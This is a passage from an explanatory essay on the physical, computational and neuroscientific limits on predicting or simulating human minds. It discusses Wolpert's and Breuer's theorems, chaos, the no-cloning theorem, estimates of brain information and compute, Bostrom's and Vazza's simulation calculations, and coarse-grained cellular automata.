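Wolpert shows that this apparent trick question can take the form of an ordinary question about the future. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics fix which states at midnight follow from the possible states at noon in which the device's screen shows "yes". Suppose the device is asked at noon whether the universe will be outside that group of midnight states. The universe will be outside it if and only if the screen showed "no", so the device gets this wrong too. Extra time to calculate doesn't help, and neither does writing the correct answer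 into its program beforehand. The result would hold even for a machine more powerful than any ordinary computer.

This result is compatible with Wolpert's other proof, which shows that a computer could simulate a universe containing itself. The computer in that proof describes its own earlier state, whereas this device has to be right about the answer it is giving.

Wolpert's theorem therefore rules out a machine that can predict everything perfectly. It doesn't make any particular person unpredictable, unless her choice always contradicts the machine's answer, as the woman's does when she reads the forecast. Wolpert also proves that for any single fact Γ there is a possible device that infers it, but this shows only that success is logically possible. The device in his proof succeeds because its setup forces the universe into a history where the right answer is "no", which isn't forecasting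 in the ordinary sense.

### Two machines that predict each other

Wolpert also considers two devices that can each be set up in any way, however the other is set up. He proves that they cannot both infer each other. If the first could infer the second, it would have a setup that guarantees the two devices give the same answer (*Y*₁ = *Y*₂). If the second could infer the first, it would have a setup that guarantees they give opposite answers (*Y*₂ = −*Y*₁), since it must also be able to answer the question "Is the other device's answer no?" Both setups could be used at once, but the two answers cannot be both the same and opposite.

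If a person and an AI count as two such devices, at least one of them must sometimes be wrong about the other. The theorem doesn't determine which one, but it is more likely to be the person. The theorem matters more for acausal threats, which work only if each side can predict the other, because it implies that the two can't both predict each other perfectly.

Near-perfect prediction is a different matter. Wolpert extends his framework to probabilities by measuring a device's accuracy, ε, as how often it is right minus how often it is wrong, averaged over the questions it might face with the best setup for each. A device that is always right scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. For two devices whose setups are independent, each with only two possible setups that are equally likely, he proves that

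ε₁ε₂ ≤ 1/4.

For instance, both devices could score one half by being right three times out of four. The formulas in his proof also imply that the two scores can't add up to more than 1, so if one device predicts the other perfectly, the other predicts it no better than chance.

This limit is so strict because each device has only two setups. If each has 1,000 equally likely setups instead, the conflict in the proof becomes rare. When the first device is in the setup that is supposed to match the second, the second is in the conflicting setup only one time in 1,000. The theorem then allows each device to be right about the other at least 999 times in 1,000 when it uses its best setup.

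### Measuring a system from inside it

Thomas Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds whether the system is classical or quantum and whether or not its laws involve chance. A machine that is part of what it forecasts therefore can't completely measure the state its forecast starts from.

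In the ten-switch world with a three-switch memory, for example, two states can differ in the other seven switches while the memory stays the same, and so does the computer's record of the present. Breuer's argument doesn't rely on counting states, so it also applies to an observer with unlimited memory, as long as the whole system can differ in ways that leave the observer unchanged.

Breuer's result rules out a machine having perfect knowledge of any system that includes it. An AI studying a person is outside her, so this limit affects its forecasts of her only if the two interact. Her next move may then depend on details of the AI's own state that it can't fully measure. That could prevent a perfect forecast of a long conversation, but the forecast could still be good without those details. The limit doesn't apply if she died before the AI existed, because the two never interact.

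### Chaos and measurement

Chaos limits prediction even when the machine stands entirely apart from what it is predicting. In a chaotic system, a small error δ₀ in measuring the starting conditions grows exponentially, so that after a time *t* it is roughly

δ(*t*) = δ₀e^(λ*t*),

where λ measures how quickly nearby starting points separate. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it is useful for about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). Because of the logarithm, large improvements in measurement buy little extra time. If errors doubled every day, instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend a forecast by about ten days, and instruments a million times more accurate by about twenty.

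Detailed weather forecasts stop being useful after roughly ten days, when the average weather for that time of year is a better guide. Better instruments can't push this limit back indefinitely, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. Chaos therefore rules out perfect long-range prediction, but it often leaves statistical prediction intact. For example, we can still predict that January in Oslo will be cold. In some chaotic systems, however, even the long-run statistics change unpredictably.

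Researchers have found chaotic behaviour in single neurons and small networks of neurons, though the same cells can behave regularly under other conditions. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies atomic-scale disturbances until they change what a person does. If it does, a machine couldn't forecast a person's every thought for the next week. But a woman who has refused meat for twenty years will probably refuse it again tonight, even if a few of her neurons behave unpredictably. Chaos matters most when she is almost evenly torn between two options, because a small disturbance can then change which one she chooses.

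Chaos would also prevent anyone from recovering a dead person's decisions by simulating her brain forward from childhood, since nobody measured its starting state.

### Copying a brain

Quantum mechanics might prevent a machine from ever learning the state of a brain in full, even with perfect instruments. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a mixture of its two basic states, written *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit. It would turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum processes act separately on each part of a mixture, so it would turn the mixed state into

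*a*|00⟩ + *b*|11⟩.

But two genuine copies of the mixed state would be

*a*²|00⟩ + *ab*|01⟩ + *ab*|10⟩ + *b*²|11⟩.

The two expressions match only if *a* or *b* is zero, which means the qubit was an ordinary 0 or 1. So no machine can copy every unknown quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because measurement generally disturbs it and reveals only part of its state.

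In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson speculates that a machine might be unable to give even the correct odds of what a person will do, as it could for a coin toss. Some quantum states may have survived undisturbed since the early universe, and chaos in the brain might magnify their effects until they influence whether a neuron fires. A machine couldn't copy these states, or measure them without disturbing them, and Aaronson supposes that nobody could assign them reliable probabilities. He doesn't claim to have shown that brains work this way, and he says neuroscience could refute the idea.

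The argument applies only to machines inside our universe. In a comment under his later post, *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson distinguishes a simulator who has to "laboriously reconstruct" the state of the world from one outside it, who could choose the initial conditions. An AI that people built would be inside the universe, so it would have to reconstruct that state.

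One common reply is that the brain is too warm and wet to preserve quantum states. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that such states would last less than a trillionth of a second in the brain, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second or longer to act. This is a serious problem for theories in which the brain works as a quantum computer. Aaronson's suggestion doesn't require a quantum computer, though, because a single quantum event could affect whether a neuron fires even if the quantum state disappeared immediately afterward.

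A better reply is that the parts of the brain that matter for behaviour may be copyable. The no-cloning theorem doesn't stop anyone from copying ordinary information, such as the pattern of connections between neurons, or from making an imperfect copy of the rest. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients wake up with their memories and personalities intact. This suggests that the brain stores them in sturdy structures. The no-cloning theorem may rule out a perfect copy and, if Aaronson is right, perfect prediction too. It would rule out good prediction only if fragile quantum states often swayed people's choices, and nobody has shown that they do.

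### Whether a computer could calculate physics at all

All these arguments are compatible with the possibility that the laws of physics are computable. Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and two colleagues reject that possibility in their 2025 paper, which relies on the "truth predicate". They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, in which theorems follow from a list of axioms by fixed rules. Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and his colleagues infer from this that no computer could simulate the universe.

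This inference is mistaken because running a set of rules doesn't require proving everything that is true of them. Players of Conway's Game of Life have built patterns that work as general-purpose computers, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Yet an ordinary laptop can run the game without error. Likewise, a simulator of our universe would only have to calculate each state from the one before, without settling every question about where the states will lead.

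Long before that paper appeared, Aaronson challenged anyone who thinks that no computer could simulate the observable universe, even in principle. He asked whether they believe somebody could build a device to solve the halting problem, which means deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. If not, he asked, how does the universe avoid being computational? He argued from theories of quantum gravity that an ordinary computer could simulate the observable universe in roughly 2 to the power of 10¹²² steps. No such computer could exist in our universe, but he was answering a claim about what is possible in principle. Hossenfelder replied to his post that nobody yet knows how to do such a simulation, which is fair, since the theory of quantum gravity is unfinished.

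In the same discussion, Aaronson describes the physicist Roger Penrose's example of where physics might be uncomputable. Some proposals for quantum gravity add up contributions from all possible four-dimensional shapes, and no algorithm can always tell whether two such shapes are equivalent. Another reader pointed out that the same totals might be computable another way.

Other writers look for something in the mind that can't be computed. Syropoulos (2018), in *Can we debug the Universe?*, argues that people can do what no computer can, and gives Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem as evidence. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A computer that checked every combination of numbers would never finish. But Wiles wrote a finite proof instead of checking every combination, and a computer can search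 for proofs too.

Even if physics were uncomputable, that alone would not rule out good predictions of people, or even perfect predictions of a particular choice. Results like the halting problem show that no single program can answer every question in certain infinite sets. Whether a woman will press the left or right button is a single question with two possible answers, so one of two short programs, "print left" or "print right", must be correct. The machine would still have to find out which one.

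## How much computing would it take to simulate only the human minds?

If a computer can simulate the minds and fake the rest of the universe, it needs only the memory and calculation for one mind, multiplied by the number of people. Estimates of how much information one mind contains range from about 10⁹ to about 10⁴² bits. They differ so much mostly because they measure different things.

### How much one mind contains

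The lowest figure comes from *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986), which estimates how much a normal adult has learned from experience and still retains. Landauer used measured rates at which people take information into long-term memory and lose it. He also calculated how much they would have to know to perform as well as they do on tasks that rely on memory. The estimates were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

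Measuring what people do gives a slightly higher figure. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed activities such as typing, movement and perception, and found that people handle about 10 bits a second in nearly all of them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate counts only information that changes the outcome of the task, so how hard a typist strikes the keys doesn't count. If she types ten characters a second, and the context leaves about one bit of uncertainty over each, she is working at 10 bits a second. Over eighty years of sixteen-hour days, that rate adds up to about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits.

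That might be enough to write down everything a person chose to do, but a computer couldn't work out from a list of her past choices what she would have done in other circumstances. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate her style and opinions well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will probably invent one. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of her brain.

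To emulate the brain, a computer would need a record of its synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* gives estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses per brain, each of which might hold a few bits. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to estimate the number of bits per synapse. In rat brain tissue, they looked for places where one neuron's output fibre forms two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. These two synapses ought to be the same size because they have had the same history of signals. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's size. The smaller the difference, the more distinct sizes a synapse can reliably have, and so the more bits it can hold.

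*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* estimates that each dendritic spine (the small bump on which many synapses sit) can store 1.9 to 3.4 bits, equivalent to about 4 to 10 distinguishable states. That is (1–1.5) × 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre of cortex. A human cortex is roughly 500 cubic centimetres, so it could hold a little less than 10¹⁵ bits.

This is about a million times Landauer's figure, but it measures capacity rather than content. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes what an ideal observer could read by inspecting every synapse from what a network of neurons can store and safely retrieve by firing. Landauer speculated that people recall facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than its contents require. An AI running an emulation is in the ideal observer's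 position, so it has to copy every synapse unless it knows which ones it can ignore.

The simulation also has to record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, over ten times as many as recording the synapse's strength. For 10¹⁵ synapses, the wiring would take up to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, although most connections are local, so an efficient code could use fewer.

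Producing this record would take much more storage than keeping it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain, detailed enough to trace its wiring, would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or around 2 × 10²² bits. Nobody would need most of this data after the tracing, and recent methods can compress such images by a factor of up to 128.

Bekenstein's limit gives the highest figure, about 2 × 10⁴² bits for an object with the mass and size of a brain. It includes every state that any matter in that space could be in. The limit would be the same for water of equal mass and size, so we can learn almost nothing about minds from it.

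The next table shows these figures multiplied by the 8 billion people now alive and by the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived, with everything rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| What the figure counts | One person (bits) | Everyone alive | Everyone who has lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information she remembers | 10⁹ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |
| Information in a lifetime's behaviour | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ |
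| Strengths of her synapses | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Images of her whole brain | 10²² | 10³² | 10³³ |
| Physical maximum | 10⁴² | 10⁵² | 10⁵³ |

Even the largest total is far smaller than the 10⁹⁰ bits that Lloyd calculated for the matter in the universe. The one-kilogram "ultimate laptop", with 10³¹ bits, could store 100,000 copies of the synapse data for everyone who has ever lived. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but the counting argument doesn't rule out simulating every human mind.

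An AI might also save memory by storing one copy of the features that all human brains share, then recording how each person differs. Based on Landauer's figure, the part people learn from experience could be quite small. But nobody knows how to separate it from the rest of the brain's wiring.

### How fast the computer would have to be

Estimates of speed differ for much the same reason. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) cites two. The first starts with the nervous tissue in the retina that sharpens contrast, which engineers have already imitated in silicon. Scaling its computing requirements up to the whole brain gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The second multiplies the number of synapses by how often they fire, and gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷.

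In their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate one human brain at several levels of detail. A model that treats neurons as simple units sending spikes to one another would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Modelling the electrical currents inside each neuron would need about 10²², and following individual molecules would need about 10⁴³.

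Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) addresses the different question of how fast a computer must be to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. The brain's power supply is one reason to expect a ceiling. It is about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A simulation of every molecule would take vastly more computing than this because it would also calculate a great deal of molecular motion that contributes nothing to thought.

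A computer could match a person at chess or accountancy without resembling them at all, so Carlsmith's figure is a poor guide to how much computing it would take to emulate a particular person.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing available for AI, estimated at the start of 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. Each H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the world's AI chips together could do about 1.5 × 10²². The total has certainly grown since.

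| Level of detail | Operations per second for one person | For everyone alive | People the world's AI chips could run at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to match a brain's abilities | 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 15 million |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 15,000 |
| Currents inside neurons | 10²² | 8 × 10³¹ | 1 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 8 × 10⁵² | none |

The last column is too generous because it leaves out memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the speed of the connections between processors, rather than calculation. They estimate that each neuron in a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At the same rates, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need up to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell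 Ultra, one of the largest processors available in 2025, has 288 gigabytes, so simulating one person would take between 4,500 and 9,000 of them. Fifteen million H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, could hold fewer than a thousand people at once, and perhaps even fewer because human neurons tend to have more synapses than mouse neurons.

Predicting one decision, however, doesn't require simulating a whole life. Ten minutes of one person's thought, at 10¹⁸ operations a second, takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. In principle, the world's AI chips could do that in 0.04 seconds if they already had an accurate model of the person's brain as it was at the start of the ten minutes.

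### Bostrom's sum for the whole of history

Bostrom wanted to know whether an advanced civilisation could simulate the entire mental history of humankind. He multiplied the number of people who have lived by the average length of a life and the speed of a brain:

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds a year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

The product is 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. Bostrom gives 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is too low by a factor of fifteen. The error dates back to an earlier draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom 2001), which does the same calculation with only 3 million seconds in a year. It gives a range of 10³² to 10³⁵, also one-fifteenth of the product of its own factors. In 2003 Bostrom corrected the number of seconds and raised the range by a factor of ten, but he did not correct the other error.

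The error makes little difference to Bostrom's argument. He compares the total with a computer the mass of a large planet, which he takes to perform 10⁴² operations a second, and concludes that it could simulate all of history using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. With the corrected product, the highest estimate of the computation needed takes fifteen millionths. Greene's claim that one computer could run human history a million times every second matches the highest operation count in Bostrom's printed range. With the corrected counts, the computer could run it about 67,000 to 67 million times a second.

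The size of the imagined computer matters much more. The figure of 10⁴² comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury, and no one is close to building a computer that powerful. The world's AI chips at the start of 2026 would need about 32,000 to 32 million years to do the same work, even if they had enough memory.

The amount of computing also depends on the level of detail. If each brain took 10²² operations a second, the planet-sized computer would still finish in about a second and a half. Simulating every molecule in every brain would take it more than three thousand times the present age of the universe. Going from spiking neurons to molecules multiplies the computing needed by 10²⁵, while going from one person to everyone who has ever lived multiplies it by 10¹¹.

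### Surroundings on demand

Bostrom's estimate covers only brains. He assumes that the world around them would add little, because a simulator only has to keep the people inside from noticing anything odd. It could leave out most of the Earth's interior and nearly all the detail of distant galaxies. It might have to simulate furniture and buildings in inhabited places all the time, but it could generate what someone sees through a microscope only when she looks. Each person's sensory input would also take little computing to supply, at no more than about 10⁸ bits a second.

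Computers inside the simulation are an exception. People can independently check the results computers produce, so the simulator may have to track every logic element in every machine.

Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, compares the method to video games, which draw only what the player can see and may create new landscape as she walks into it. He adds that human brains already produce dreams that seem real to the dreamer. If the people in a simulation noticed a mistake, the simulator could edit their memories or rerun the scene from an earlier point.

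These tricks work better for making a believable world than for predicting a real person. Suppose an AI wants to know whether a woman forgave her brother after finding a letter in a drawer. An invented letter might look authentic to the simulated woman but lead her to a different decision. If the AI then edited her memory to hide an error, she would have had an experience that the real woman never had.

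A simulator can also use less computing by putting many people in one world. If a mind takes *M* units of computing to simulate and its surroundings take *E*, then *N* separate simulations take *N*(*M* + *E*), but *N* people who share their surroundings take only *NM* + *E*. A thousand villagers, for example, can share one model of their church. But the villagers talk to each other, so the computer has to run them together and keep what each has seen consistent with what the others have seen. It can no longer save memory by simulating them one at a time.

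### What it would cost in energy

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza calculates the energy needed to simulate physical objects. He finds the largest number of bits an object could contain and multiplies it by the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. That heat is *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature at which the computer releases it. He keeps the estimate low by setting *T* at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space.

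By this method, storing the visible universe in full detail would take about 3 × 10³⁰ times as much energy as the universe contains. Storing the Earth alone would take roughly the energy contained in a globular cluster, a dense group of hundreds of thousands of stars. Each step of the simulation would use about as much again.

Vazza then tries a less detailed Earth, just fine enough to match the results of physicists' experiments on Earth. Neutrinos, particles that pass through the whole planet and that detectors occasionally catch, require the finest resolution. The most energetic of these have a wavelength of about 10⁻²¹ centimetres, and a simulation with coarser cells would get them wrong. An Earth at this resolution takes 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits, and storing it requires only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes.

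Light crosses one of the cells in about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so running the simulation would take more than 10³¹ steps for every simulated second. Even a black hole, which in theory would be the fastest possible computer, would need between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 1.3 million to about 100 million years, to simulate one second. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, which is ten times too high.) If much longer steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds were enough, he calculates that each simulated second would take between 40 seconds and nearly three hours to compute, but would need a power supply comparable to that of merging galaxy clusters or the brightest quasars.

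Vazza makes the debatable assumption that storing a bit takes as much energy as erasing one, though he acknowledges in a footnote that computers can in principle do some calculations without erasing anything. His conclusion that nobody will simulate the whole Earth this finely still seems safe. Bostrom replies in his FAQ that critics who assume a comprehensive simulation "miss the point", because his argument does not depend on one.

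Vazza anticipates this reply and concedes that simulating a single person's brain, and presenting everything else to it as a hallucination, faces no obvious physical limit. But he thinks simulating many people who share a consistent world "quickly escalates" into a detailed model of the Earth once they begin doing experiments. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* objects that he asserts this without showing it. A simulator could supply a suitable reading whenever a detector is due to produce one, without calculating the path of every neutrino through the planet.

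The objection is persuasive for most of the people an AI might want to simulate. Physicists first reported energetic neutrinos from beyond the solar system in 2013, and very few people have ever operated a detector. A medieval farmer's world did not have to agree with any experiment at that scale. Vazza has a better case for a simulated society of modern scientists, who can check their instruments against each other in many ways, but he doesn't show that a simulator would have to compute the physics in full to pass all those checks.

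His method gives a very different answer for minds alone. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation in the upper end of Bostrom's corrected estimate erased one bit, simulating the mental history of humankind would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ joules, which the world now uses in about forty minutes. Real computers are far less efficient. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, so present chips would need about 17,000 years of the world's energy supply to do the same work. That would be wholly impractical, but it isn't physically impossible in the way that simulating the universe is.

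### What brain emulation can do now

No computer today can emulate a person, and more processors would not change that. Zanichelli and colleagues, whose report covers the field up to September 2025, say that what is mainly lacking is data about brains.

An emulation needs a map of how the neurons connect and a record of how they behave. Researchers have complete wiring maps for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, which has well over 100,000. They have also imaged the entire brain of a larval zebrafish but were still correcting its wiring map. In the mouse, they have densely mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or roughly a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified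 in it.

Mapping has become much cheaper. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

Recording neurons' activity is harder than mapping them. No one has recorded every signal from 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's nervous system, but they are usually too slow to catch each signal. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, or 1 per cent of the brain. Researchers can take their time slicing and photographing a preserved brain to map it, but recording requires a living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording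 in mammals to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, and hope that researchers will learn to infer how neurons behave from how they look.

Models built from these data can reproduce particular worm behaviours in simulated bodies, and models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Some groups have also run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain. These runs used simplified neurons to test whether the hardware could handle a network that size, and they did not model any particular person's brain.

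Researchers also don't know how much detail an emulation needs. Besides neurons and synapses, it might have to include hormones, other chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond, and the cells that surround neurons. Most existing models leave these out. Zanichelli and colleagues propose testing this in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure nearly everything and then see which omissions make an emulation inaccurate. Until researchers do this, nobody can say which row of the tables above applies to a faithful emulation of a person.

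### Minds elsewhere

These totals cover only humans. The size objection is about everyone in the universe, and nobody knows whether minds exist on other planets, how many there are, or where to look.

The number of minds alone might not be too great for a large enough computer. Suppose that each of 10²² stars had a planet whose inhabitants took as much computing to simulate as the whole of human history. At the top of Bostrom's corrected range, simulating them all would take about 10⁵⁹ operations. A planet-sized computer would need about five billion years for this, but the total is far below 10¹²⁰, Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the universe could have performed so far. An infinite universe might contain infinitely many minds, and no finite computer could simulate them all.

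The AI would also have to know which minds to simulate, because it couldn't run every possible mind. Even if 10⁹ bits captured everything distinctive about a person, there would be 2 to the power of 10⁹ possible people, a number with about 300 million digits, while 10¹²⁰ has 121. The AI would have no evidence about individual inhabitants of planets so distant that no signal from them has ever arrived. It might make reasonable guesses about what such minds are generally like, but it could not check whether any of its models matched a real individual.

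## How much detail can a model leave out and still predict what people do?

Modelling a brain as spiking neurons instead of molecules cuts the computing needed by a factor of 10²⁵, but this only helps a forecaster if the simpler model still predicts accurately. Researchers have worked out exact conditions under which a simplified model stays accurate. They have tested these conditions mostly on very simple artificial worlds, and nobody knows how closely people meet them.

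### Why an agent's model has to be smaller than its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from the outside and can hold all of it in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. In the standard account of learning, an agent starts with a list of the ways the world might be and rules out those that conflict with what it observes, but Emmy can't store even one of those possibilities in full.

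An agent needs models that describe tables and chairs and leave out the atoms. Demski and Garrabrant point out that there is no good general theory of how an agent should move between models at different levels of detail, or what it should do when their predictions conflict. An AI would have this problem if its model of a woman's habits predicted that she would stay at home and its model of her brain predicted that she would go out.

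Javed and Sutton (2024) named a related idea, the "big world hypothesis", which says that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues write in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) that such an agent can't keep everything it learns, so it has to be good at choosing what to take in and what to forget. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the more optimistic view that AI systems trained on enough varied data will converge on whatever process generates reality. Both could be true, because a world like the Game of Life can have very simple laws and an enormous state. Demski and Garrabrant likewise allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the world's exact laws and starting state but be able to work out their consequences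 only roughly.

The hypothesis is a claim about typical problems, and Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues turn part of it into a theorem in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025). They imagine an unlimited world, such as the Game of Life, that can run any program and in which each part changes according to its near neighbours. An agent in such a world is a finite pattern, like a small computer built out of live cells. They prove that an agent's capacity can't exceed the size of its internal state, so there are always patterns of behaviour it can't produce, however large it is. They also prove that an agent does worse if it ever stops learning, but only for agents that pursue a goal the researchers devised, which rewards behaviour that is complex yet predictable from past experience.

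Like the counting argument, these results show that an AI must simplify its world as a whole, but not that it must simplify any one person, because an AI in a large data centre could have far more memory than a brain needs. But predicting one thing exactly soon requires information about everything around it. To know whether a cell in the Game of Life will be alive after one step, a computer needs the 3 by 3 block of cells centred on it. After two steps it needs a 5 by 5 block, and after 100 steps a block of 40,401 cells. In our universe, influences travel no faster than light, so an exact forecast of a woman's next hour could depend on anything in a region that reaches past Jupiter. The size objection is therefore right that an exact model of a person has to include a great deal besides that person, and a forecaster can avoid this only by settling for an approximate prediction.

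### When a simplified model gives the right answer

Coarse-graining, or describing a system with fewer variables, works perfectly if a forecaster gets the same result whether she simplifies before or after letting time pass. Let *a* be the detailed state, *F* the rule that moves it forward one step, *P* the simplification, and *G* the rule of the simplified model. The condition is that, for some number of steps *T* and every possible starting state *a*,

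*P*(*F*ᵀ(*a*)) = *G*(*P*(*a*)).

On the left, the detailed system runs for *T* steps, and then the forecaster simplifies the result. On the right, she simplifies the starting state and then runs only the simple model, for one of its own steps.

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld give a traffic example. A road is a row of segments, each of which holds one car (1) or none (0). At every step, a car moves one segment to the right if that segment is empty, and otherwise stays put. The simplification groups the segments into pairs and records only the number of cars in each pair. In the following case, the road is empty on both sides of the stretch shown.

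| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Road at the start** | 11 | 10 | 00 | 10 | 00 |
| **Road after one step** | 11 | 01 | 00 | 01 | 00 |
| **Road after two steps** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 10 |
| **Cars at the start** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cars after two steps** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A forecaster can get the last row from the one above it without looking at the road. Over two steps, exactly one car moves from one pair to the next if the first pair has any cars and the second isn't full. Otherwise none does. Here one car moves from pair 1 to pair 2, one from pair 2 to pair 3, and one from pair 4 to pair 5. This rule gives the right counts for every possible road, even though the counts don't show which segment of a pair a lone car is in.

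Other simplifications of the same road fail, such as recording only whether each pair has any cars. With empty road on both sides, a pair with one car will be empty after two steps, while a pair with two cars will still have one. Both pairs start with the same record but end with different ones, so no rule could predict the later record from the earlier one. A model of a person can fail in the same way. If it tracks what a woman spends but ignores her debts, two women with identical records may behave quite differently next month.

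According to the review *Emergence* (2025), a simplified level is "informationally closed" if knowing the details underneath wouldn't help someone forecast it. The road meets this standard, but few models of people come close. A forecaster who can accept some mistakes may not need a model that meets it exactly, although mistakes can build up in a model that runs for many steps.

### Systems that have to be run

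The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that for some systems, a computer can learn the state after a million steps only by working through all million steps or doing an equally long calculation. He calls this computational irreducibility, and has suggested that it explains why complex systems are so hard to understand. If people are irreducible in this way, emulating someone in full might be the only way to find out what she will do.

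Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, object that this assumes the forecaster wants every detail. They tested this on the 256 simplest cellular automata, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each is a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next colour for each of the eight possible arrangements of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The researchers grouped cells into blocks and had a computer search for simplifications that met the condition exactly. They found at least one for 240 of the rules. They suspected that the search failed on the other 16 for lack of computing power, but they didn't know whether there was a deeper reason.

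Rule 146 is the most encouraging case. Its patterns look random, but a forecaster can divide the row into blocks of three cells, mark a block black only when all three cells are black, and find that the blocks follow a very simple rule. A block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Each solid black region loses one block from each end at every step of the simple model, which is three steps of the original. The forecaster can therefore work out, without running the system, that a region of 300 black cells, or 100 blocks, will be gone after 150 of the original steps.

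The figure of 240 is weaker evidence that people are predictable than it seems, because a simplified version of a rule can be as hard to forecast as the original. Also, nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. The only one of the 256 rules with such a proof was rule 110, which can carry out any computation a general-purpose computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a predictable simplification of rule 110, but it records only whether a block of five cells shows the pattern white, black, white, black, white. The rule never produces that pattern, so the forecast is always "no", which is correct but useless.

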